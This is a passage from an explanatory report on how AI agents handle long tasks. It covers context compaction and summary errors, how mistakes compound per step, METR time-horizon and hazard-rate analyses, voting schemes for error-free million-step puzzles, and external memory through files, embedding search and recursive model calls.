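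Exempting some text from rewriting can stop losses from building up. Wang and colleagues' separate list of constraints works this way. If such a list captures 90% of a user's instructions, it will still contain 90% after ten compactions, whereas a summary that keeps 90% per round will contain 35%. The ProgramBench rules would have survived if OpenCode had kept the first message, and Salle and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of compaction methods in which the harness kept it. But an appended list grows as notes are added. A thousand notes of 30 tokens each take up 30,000 tokens in every prompt, and in a long enough project the notes would eventually have to be compacted too.

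Access to the originals also keeps losses from becoming permanent, as the archive did in Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment. But the agent has to realize that something is missing, and an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues tested a version that saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, this made no clear difference for the million-token models, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38. The researchers did not report how often the agents opened the file.

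The remaining possibility is a summary large enough to hold everything the agent will need later, which may be much less than everything that happened. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. For example, to report the average of a long series of measurements, an agent needs only the running total and the count. It can discard each measurement after updating them, and the average will still be exact after a million updates.

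*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. If the model sees only the previous summary and the latest text, it loses any relevant detail that the summary omits unless that detail comes up again, and these losses accumulate over the updates. The researchers show that the losses disappear if the size limit leaves enough room to keep a sufficient summary up to date. Below that size, some loss is unavoidable because each token can carry only a limited number of bits.

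Their experiments show how much depends on what the summary keeps. Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens, updated a summary after each piece, and then answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a third of a point, so random guessing would average zero. With ordinary instructions, the model scored 31% when the summary was limited to 500 tokens and 64% when the limit was 2,000. After training to keep what later questions would need, it scored 66% with only 500 tokens, and a larger summary brought almost no further gain.

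Details from early in a paper were harder to keep. Some questions covered technical points that appeared only in the third to seventh pieces and so had to survive 13 to 22 further updates. The untrained model scored 17% on these questions and the trained model scored 49%. The questions may also have been harder to begin with. Still, the trained model's score would be very unlikely if every update removed even a tenth of the relevant details.

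During training, Jeong and colleagues could show the model many examples of the questions it would face, an advantage that a working agent often lacks. For example, a programmer may change her mind halfway through a project and make a detail relevant that no reasonable summary would have included.

### When a summary is worse than no summary

The data processing inequality limits how much true information a later summary can contain, but it doesn't prevent a summary from adding something false. In the paper-reading test, Jeong and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate good summaries. By the end of a paper, 12% of the claims in the trained model's summary contradicted the source, compared with 0.5% for the untrained model. The researchers attribute the higher rate to mistakes that built up over as many as 25 updates.

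Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, shows why this can leave a model worse off than it would be with no memory. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. Someone misstates the cost of the pens as $27, so the model concludes that the total is $55 instead of $46. A typical summary keeps the conclusion and drops the prices. Later, a user points out that the pens were added up incorrectly, without giving the right figure. The model can't redo the calculation because the prices are gone, but the summary still lists the total as $55.

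Four of the eight models that Kwon tested confidently repeated the wrong total when given the bad summary, although the models abstained when their memory was empty. With the bad summary, the OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined to answer if they could. But when they had to fill in a form with no way to abstain, as many software tools require, they gave the wrong value between 72% and 100% of the time. They never gave that value when they filled in the same form with an empty memory.

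Kwon planted the mistakes and, in the main tests, wrote the summaries from a template designed to leave out the working, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. They also don't show that summaries do more harm than good in general. In real use, a summary with one wrong figure also contains many right ones, which an empty memory would lack.

Evidence from more natural conversations is less clear. Jeong and colleagues gave an assistant only the most recent exchange and a running summary of what the user wanted. With summaries from two of the trained models, GPT-4.1 rated the user's satisfaction about 0.3 points lower on a ten-point scale than with no summary. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate summaries. However, the untrained model's summaries contained more contradictions than either trained model's but lowered satisfaction by only 0.09, so inaccuracy can't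 be the whole explanation.

Kwon proposes keeping the inputs and dropping the conclusion when space is short, since a model can recompute a total from the prices but not the prices from a total. When a note of the same length contained the prices, the models could correct the mistake. Padding the bad summary with extra text did not help, so the improvement came from the content. When a model wrote the note itself from a one-line instruction to keep the source, a weak model's notes allowed a correction 49% to 88% of the time, and a frontier model's notes always did. The method works only when the inputs are short and easy to identify, so it can't be used for a conclusion based on 50 files, because that much evidence won't fit in a summary.

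## How mistakes build up over long tasks

An agent that loses no information during compaction can still fail a long project, because any step might go wrong. According to the argument's fourth premise, mistakes compound until failure is almost certain. How quickly this happens depends on the error rate per step and how many mistakes the agent repairs.

### LeCun's formula

The best-known version of the premise comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In March 2023 he presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it. LeCun let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

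(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This is the report's opening formula for error-free work, with tokens as the steps. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes LeCun's condition, "assuming independence of errors". In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem. He thought the solution was a model that doesn't generate text autoregressively.

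The chance of success falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) steps. For an even chance, this is about 0.69/*e*.

| Error rate per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

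Repairing mistakes also slows the decline in an agent's chance of success, though the decline is still exponential. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and immediately repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of success then falls to half after about 693 steps instead of 69.

Success falls toward zero over a long task only if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a chance *r* at each later step of finding the mistake and getting back on track. Its chance of being on track then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, this is 91%, however long the task.

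### Where the assumptions hold

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's formula but treats it as an empirical question whether its assumptions of a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery hold. If a model with recoverable errors fits the data better, the formula is the wrong description of the system.

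The no-recovery assumption is especially doubtful for single tokens. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer and then correct it later in the same output. In that case, the probability of error rises and then falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

The formula fits results better on mechanical tasks where every step has to be right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt included the full method, and the researchers numbered the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. As the puzzles got longer, accuracy fell much as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

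*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three types of curve to the results of 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. A constant loss per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance fell more abruptly, and strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so an error rate measured on one kind of work is a poor predictor of the error rate on another.

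### Half-lives and time horizons

The research organisation METR produces the most widely used measurements of how long a realistic task AI models can complete. It times people on tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which this success rate is 50%. The first suite had 170 tasks.

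Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Survival analysis, the statistical study of time until failure, calls this chance the hazard rate. If this rate is constant, the 50% horizon, *T* (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), acts as a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

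If the theory is right, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratio was also low for other models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25.

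Claude Opus 4.5 is much further from the prediction. On METR's original suite, its 80% and 50% time horizons were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The table compares a constant hazard rate with the type of curve METR uses, both set to a 50% success rate at the same task length.

| Time a human needs | Success with a constant hazard rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
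| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

The model does worse on short tasks than a half-life predicts and better on long ones, although METR had few tasks as long as those in the last two rows. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on.

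### How much METR's curve contributes

METR doesn't observe the 80% horizon directly. It reads both horizons from a log-logistic curve,

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets the steepness. On this curve, the 80% horizon is always 4<sup>−1/*β*</sup> times the 50% horizon. A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.58, which is a very gradual decline.

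The fitted curve has a single slope, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. A few surprising successes on day-long tasks would flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model's performance on half-hour tasks didn't change. The 27-minute estimate of that horizon is therefore much less certain than it looks.

The choice of curve probably can't explain the whole gap, though. A log-logistic curve as steep at its midpoint as a constant-hazard curve has a ratio of 0.37, about four times the figure for Opus 4.5. It seems likely that failures don't occur at a single constant rate.

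### A falling hazard rate or a mixture of tasks

One possible cause is that the hazard rate really falls within each task. An agent may be most likely to fail early, when it could misread the request or choose a bad approach, and less likely to fail once it has a working draft. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that, if so, dividing a long plan among several agents would be a mistake, because each new agent would start again at the high initial rate. By the same reasoning, resetting an agent's context could be harmful.

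The same curve can also come from tasks of mixed difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 5% chance of failure in every hour of work and the other half have a 50% chance. An agent then completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, although it is constant within every task. It seems to fall because success on the hard tasks drops faster with length, so the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

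METR's tasks seem to differ a lot in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. It also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

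Zhao proves that METR's curve can't show which of the two explanations is right. Given the right mixture of tasks, exactly the same curve, with a *β* of 0.58, could come from a rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. Succeeding twice at a one-hour task takes the same two hours of work as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rate is constant, the two outcomes are equally likely. If it rises during a task, the two short successes are more likely, because the second attempt starts again at the lower initial rate. If it falls, the single long success is more likely.

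When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The results suggested a rising rate for the five leading models in the original release. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, but METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

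The two explanations have different implications for a long project. If the hazard rate falls within a task, an agent that has worked well for a day is less likely to fail on the second day than it was on the first. If tasks differ in difficulty, some long projects are fairly safe while others are almost hopeless, and the average success rate is a poor guide to any particular one. In either case, LeCun's formula with one average error rate for all tasks cannot predict success on long ones.

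### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the constant-rate assumption on a task simple enough to rule out differences in difficulty. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had less than an even chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. The accuracy of individual turns also declined, although later turns were no harder. (The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

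Accuracy could have fallen because of context rot or because of the model's own mistakes in the history. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, models of more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at that turn fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to produce a likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

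Larger models were less affected by task length but no less affected by earlier errors. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve this problem. Removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect of those errors. This complicates the argument about context windows, because a history full of failed attempts can make another failure more likely, and an agent may do better after losing some of that history.

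Reasoning models seem to avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, which may be why the errors had little effect. Another possible reason is that their training rewards correct results more than plausible continuations. The test covered only one family of reasoning models and one very simple task. On a real project, an agent often can't ignore its earlier work because it has to build on it.

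Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. Without it, even the largest models the researchers tried could not add more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so the model could split the list into parts. The result may not hold for tasks in which each step depends on the previous one.

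### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors accumulate in tasks closer to office work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and computer code. For each document, they wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file by date. A model that made no mistakes would end with the original document. A program for each field scored how much of the content was still correct.

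The documents were mostly between 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary files. Each edit took place in a new conversation that contained the current files and the instruction, so the context window was never close to full. The table shows the average scores for five of the 19 models. The last column is calculated as if every pair of edits did as much damage as the first.

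| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. This damage was serious, but it built up more slowly than it would have at a constant rate. After 100 edits in a longer run, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7%, whereas a constant rate would have left about 5%. The test may have contributed to the slowdown, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions and the models therefore repeated some edits. An edit that has already garbled one part of a document may do little further harm there when it is repeated.

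In most rounds, the strong models restored the document almost perfectly, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Over the 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. If the risk had stayed at its first-round level, the figures would have been 49% and 78%. Differences between documents could plausibly explain the gap. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models returned the file essentially intact. Across all 52 fields, however, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11.

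More text in the prompt seemed to make the errors worse, even at these short lengths, as the argument about context windows requires. Removing the unnecessary files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after 20. Its final score was 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Context rot can't account for all of that gap, because larger documents also give a model more to get wrong.

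The test came close to LeCun's no-recovery assumption, because once an edit had removed or changed an entry, the next conversation contained only the damaged version. In ordinary work, a harness could keep the original, compare it with the edited version and reject an edit that changed a ledger's total. Laban and colleagues did give four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, but scores fell by another 6 points on average. The models often rewrote whole files instead of making precise changes. The researchers caution that this was not an advanced harness.

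The models are also improving quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7% after 20 edits. But the leading models' errors may be harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones more often kept it but introduced mistakes.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system can keep mistakes from building up even when its model makes them. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution had rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

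Their system makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call. Because no call receives the full history, earlier mistakes can't influence later calls in the way Sinha and colleagues describe. *LEAD* (2026) tested this kind of splitting on the same puzzle and a second one. It warns of a "no-recovery bottleneck", since a call that receives only a wrong position can't work out the right one from it.

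Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by voting on every move. The harness asks for the same move several times and stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently wrong with probability *e*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

*e*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

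With an error rate of 1% and a lead of three, this is about one in 970,000. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

| Required lead | Error rate of 1% per vote | Error rate of 0.1% per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | About 0 | About 0 |
| 2 | About 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.999% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 1,000. A task 1,000 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so offsetting the risk from length takes fairly few extra votes.

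The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, and a lead of three. The system completed the puzzle without a single mistake.

The calculation assumes that votes are independent. If a model gets a particular move wrong more than half the time, more voting makes the wrong answer almost certain to win. In the experiment, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The harness therefore discarded long or badly formatted replies and queried the model again. This reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

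Voting also works much better on small steps. With an error rate of 1% per move, a call that makes 100 moves is entirely right only 37% of the time, and one that makes 1,000 is almost never right. Few replies would match, and the number of replies needed to reach a decision grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole answers brought only marginal gains.

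Few tasks divide into steps as neatly as the Tower of Hanoi. A short description of the disks contains everything needed for the next step, the given strategy allows only one right move, and a program can check whether two answers are the same. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what the steps were. If five calls each drafted a reply to an unhappy customer, all five drafts could be good even though no two matched. Another model could judge whether the drafts mean the same thing, but it would also make errors. And if the important fact is in a contract that none of the five prompts includes, the calls may agree on the same wrong answer.

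## Keeping information outside the window

The usual remedy for facts missing from a prompt is external memory, meaning files, databases or search indexes that a model reads and writes through its harness. The window then only has to hold what the current step needs.

### What a bounded window can compute

Computer scientists judge what a device can compute by comparing it with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a short table of rules and a tape divided into cells. At each step the machine reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. With an unlimited tape, it can carry out any procedure that a real computer can. The time a computation takes is the number of steps, and the space is the number of cells it uses.

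*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that the length of a transformer's window corresponds to the memory a computation needs. A transformer of fixed size with a window of about *s* tokens can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with about *s* cells of tape, provided that *s* is at least the length of the input. Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the number of steps in the computation.

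A binary counter shows the difference. Suppose the window holds # 1 1 0 1, which is a marker followed by the number eleven (1011 in binary) with its last digit first. The model adds one by writing five new tokens, and the oldest token drops out of the window as each new one is written. Each new token depends only on the symbol in the oldest token and on whether there is a 1 to carry, which the newest token records.

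| Oldest token | 1 to carry? | New token | 1 to carry next? | Window afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | – | # | Yes | 1 1 0 1 # |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes | 1 0 1 # 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes | 0 1 # 0 0 |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | No | 1 # 0 0 1 |
| 1 | No | 1 | No | # 0 0 1 1 |

The window now holds 1100, which is twelve in binary. A 20-digit binary counter needs a window of only 21 tokens, although counting from zero to 1,048,575 produces about 22 million tokens. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes over a million moves, but a list of where the 20 disks are describes the position at any moment. The window has to be large enough for the working state, but it doesn't have to grow with the history.

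Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to treating such theorems as results about a single deployed model. Li and Wang's transformer needs a longer window and an adjusted position encoding for longer inputs, whereas a product has one window of fixed length. What the product can compute therefore depends on how its harness handles text that doesn't fit.

- If the harness replaces old text with a summary, the system is no more powerful than a Turing machine with a fixed amount of tape. It can't check whether two lists of any length are identical, because a long enough first list won't fit in the summary.
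- If the harness keeps the text in a queue, shows the model the front of it, and adds one token at the back for each one it removes, the system matches a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the input.
- If the model can read and write an external memory without a size limit, the system can match any Turing machine.

The proof about summaries rules out little for compaction until a task's working state approaches the fixed amount of information the window can hold. For a million-token window, that is up to 17.6 million bits.

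In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved the result about external memory for an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. The harness keeps a table of names and values. Suppose the table gives the current position as cell 42, cell 42 contains a 0, and the next instruction is A. One step then runs as follows.

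1. The harness inserts the 0 into the prompt for instruction A.
2. The model writes three assignments: put a 0 in the current cell, increase the position by one, and make B the next instruction.
3. The harness updates the table. The next prompt uses instruction B and the symbol in cell 43.

The prompts stay short however large the table becomes. Fifteen instructions and two symbols are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. One instruction ignores the symbol, so the model encounters only 29 different situations rather than 30. Schuurmans tested all of them with randomness switched off, and 29 correct answers are enough to prove that a computation of any length will be correct.

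*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers this proof weaker because the harness does some of the computation when it interprets the model's output. It gives a version without a separate memory, in which the model follows 2,027 rules and keeps extending its own text. Cui and colleagues point out that this version also changes how the system handles text, because the model can add two tokens at a step instead of one.

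### Why computability is not enough

Even if a system can provably compute something, it may do so slowly. Li and Wang's construction can take on the order of *t* × *s* tokens to simulate *t* steps on *s* cells. In the counter, adding one changes only about two digits on average, but the model has to rewrite all 21 tokens. At 65 tokens per second, generating the 22 million tokens would take nearly four days, while an ordinary program would finish almost instantly.

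The proofs also assume that every token is right. If the model made one mistake per million tokens, the chance of getting all 22 million right would be about 3 in 10 billion. Schuurmans found his model's behaviour brittle even in the 29 cases he needed. Some other models failed, the prompts had to be terse, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do one thing, otherwise do another".

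Most importantly, a Turing machine's program always specifies which cell to read next, but on a real project the model or the harness has to work out which stored text is relevant.

### Notes and files

The simplest external memory is a folder. It can contain project files, the model's notes, long tool outputs and a session log. The model finds an item by name or with a word search, then reads part of it into the prompt. If the folder includes the original history, the model can still fetch details that a summary left out. This is called reversible storage.

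Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, measured how much it can help to keep documents in a file instead of the prompt. They used 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. The coding tool OpenCode, running GPT-5, scored zero with the documents in the prompt, because they didn't fit, and 94% with them in a file. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 went from zero to 84%.

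Moving the text from the prompt to a file made little difference on OOLONG-Pairs, raising OpenCode's score only from 3.1 to 4.8 out of 100. The text is about 32,000 tokens long, so it already fits in the prompt. The benchmark's 20 questions ask for lists of pairs of entries, and the model still has to check nearly every possible pair when the text is in a file.

Notes can also be incomplete or out of date. A model can't fetch an observation that it never wrote down, and a note that the tests pass becomes wrong if a later change breaks them.

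*Beyond Compaction* proposes structured eviction, a method that uses files to decide what to delete from the prompt. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action and lists the explorations that each action relied on. When the prompt exceeds a budget of 80,000 tokens, a fixed rule deletes the oldest finished action first, since its results are already in the project's files. It deletes an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it, and it never deletes a user's message. The rule doesn't call a model, but the agent writes a short description of each exploration, and these descriptions could contain mistakes.

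In the main test, GPT-5.4 worked through the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in one continuous session of over 80 million tokens. Like other such totals, this one probably includes a lot of repeated text. Over five runs, the model solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The method's developers ran this test themselves. The tasks are unrelated, so the agent could forget each one after finishing it. The result is therefore decent evidence that text left over from earlier tasks did no harm, but it hardly tests memory.

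A smaller comparison, a case study of three projects, used linked tasks. In one sequence, agents had to add a function to the Linux kernel and then make its output available elsewhere in the system. After an ordinary compaction, one agent had to search the code again for details of its first task, while the agent with structured eviction still had them. Later in the sequence, the agent with structured eviction got stuck in a loop and needed human help.

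The developers also tried a budget of about 50,000 tokens. Accuracy didn't fall measurably, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to explore the same code again.

### Search indexes

A large store needs a way to find text without opening every file. A keyword index ranks documents by the words they share with the query. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent with a keyword index scored 51% on BrowseComp-Plus, well below the scores of agents that could work with the documents as a file. Keyword search can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question.

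Vector search is meant to solve that problem. A model turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search engine scores each passage by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers in the query's list and adding up the products. It then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores.

Using a single embedding for each passage, however, limits which combinations of passages a search can return. If three passages lay along a line in the order A, B, C, no query could have A and C as its two nearest neighbours without B. More dimensions allow more combinations, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated a lower bound on the number of dimensions a search needs.

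Suppose a search must be able to return any set of *k* passages out of *n*. All vectors have length one, and every passage in the set must score at least 2*γ* higher than every passage outside it. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + *γ*. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + *γ*)/*γ*)<sup>*d*</sup> balls. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets, then

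*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*).

The table gives this minimum for *γ* = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard.

| Passages in the index | Any 2 passages | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The true requirement is higher than the table suggests. Weller and colleagues also optimized vectors directly for the test, adding documents until the vectors could no longer return every pair. This method gives better results than any real embedding model could achieve. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough to return every pair from about 4 million documents.

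This limit alone should rarely matter for one project's memory when the agent needs two passages. Even the Linux kernel would make only about 766,000 passages of 500 tokens each. The limit is more serious for questions that need a hundred passages at once. An agent can partly avoid it by searching several times and combining the results, because the theorem applies to a single query.

Real embedding models have trouble well before this limit. Weller and colleagues built a test from simple statements about what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Even leading embedding models failed it. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such failures because they test very few combinations of relevant documents. One collection that Weller and colleagues discuss has 325,000 documents and 3,357 queries, each with 20 relevant documents, but there are about 7 × 10<sup>91</sup> possible sets of 20.

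### Recursive calls over a stored text

A program can go through the whole text and call a model on each piece, instead of searching for a few passages. Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model works this way.

1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session, where the model can run code.
2. The model receives only the text's length, a short extract from its beginning, and instructions for accessing the rest.
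3. The model writes code that searches the text or splits it up. The code can call a language model on every piece in a loop and store the answers in other variables.
4. The harness runs the code and adds only a short part of any printed output to the model's prompt.
5. The model writes more code until it has placed an answer in a designated variable.

The code could count the favourable reviews among a thousand in this way, for example.

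The table compares this method with others, using GPT-5 as the main model. Each cell gives a score out of 100 and, where available, the average cost per question. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. The Oolong texts are about 131,000 tokens long. With one level of recursion, the code can call a language model on pieces of the text, and with more levels the called models can also run code and make further calls.

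| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Oolong | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no further calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive method, one level | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
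| Recursive method, three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

The number of comparisons the task required, not compaction, probably caused the score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs that Salle and colleagues cited. GPT-5 got the same score with the whole text in its prompt, even though the text took up only about an eighth of the 272,000-token window. The 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus may also understate what compaction can do, because the researchers saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

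On BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, OpenCode with a file did slightly better than the recursive method with one level of recursion. The recursive method had a clear advantage only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on very many small comparisons. Its average cost there was moderate, but its costs varied widely. On BrowseComp-Plus, one level of recursion cost $0.99 per question with a standard deviation of $1.22, because some runs kept making calls without finding an answer.

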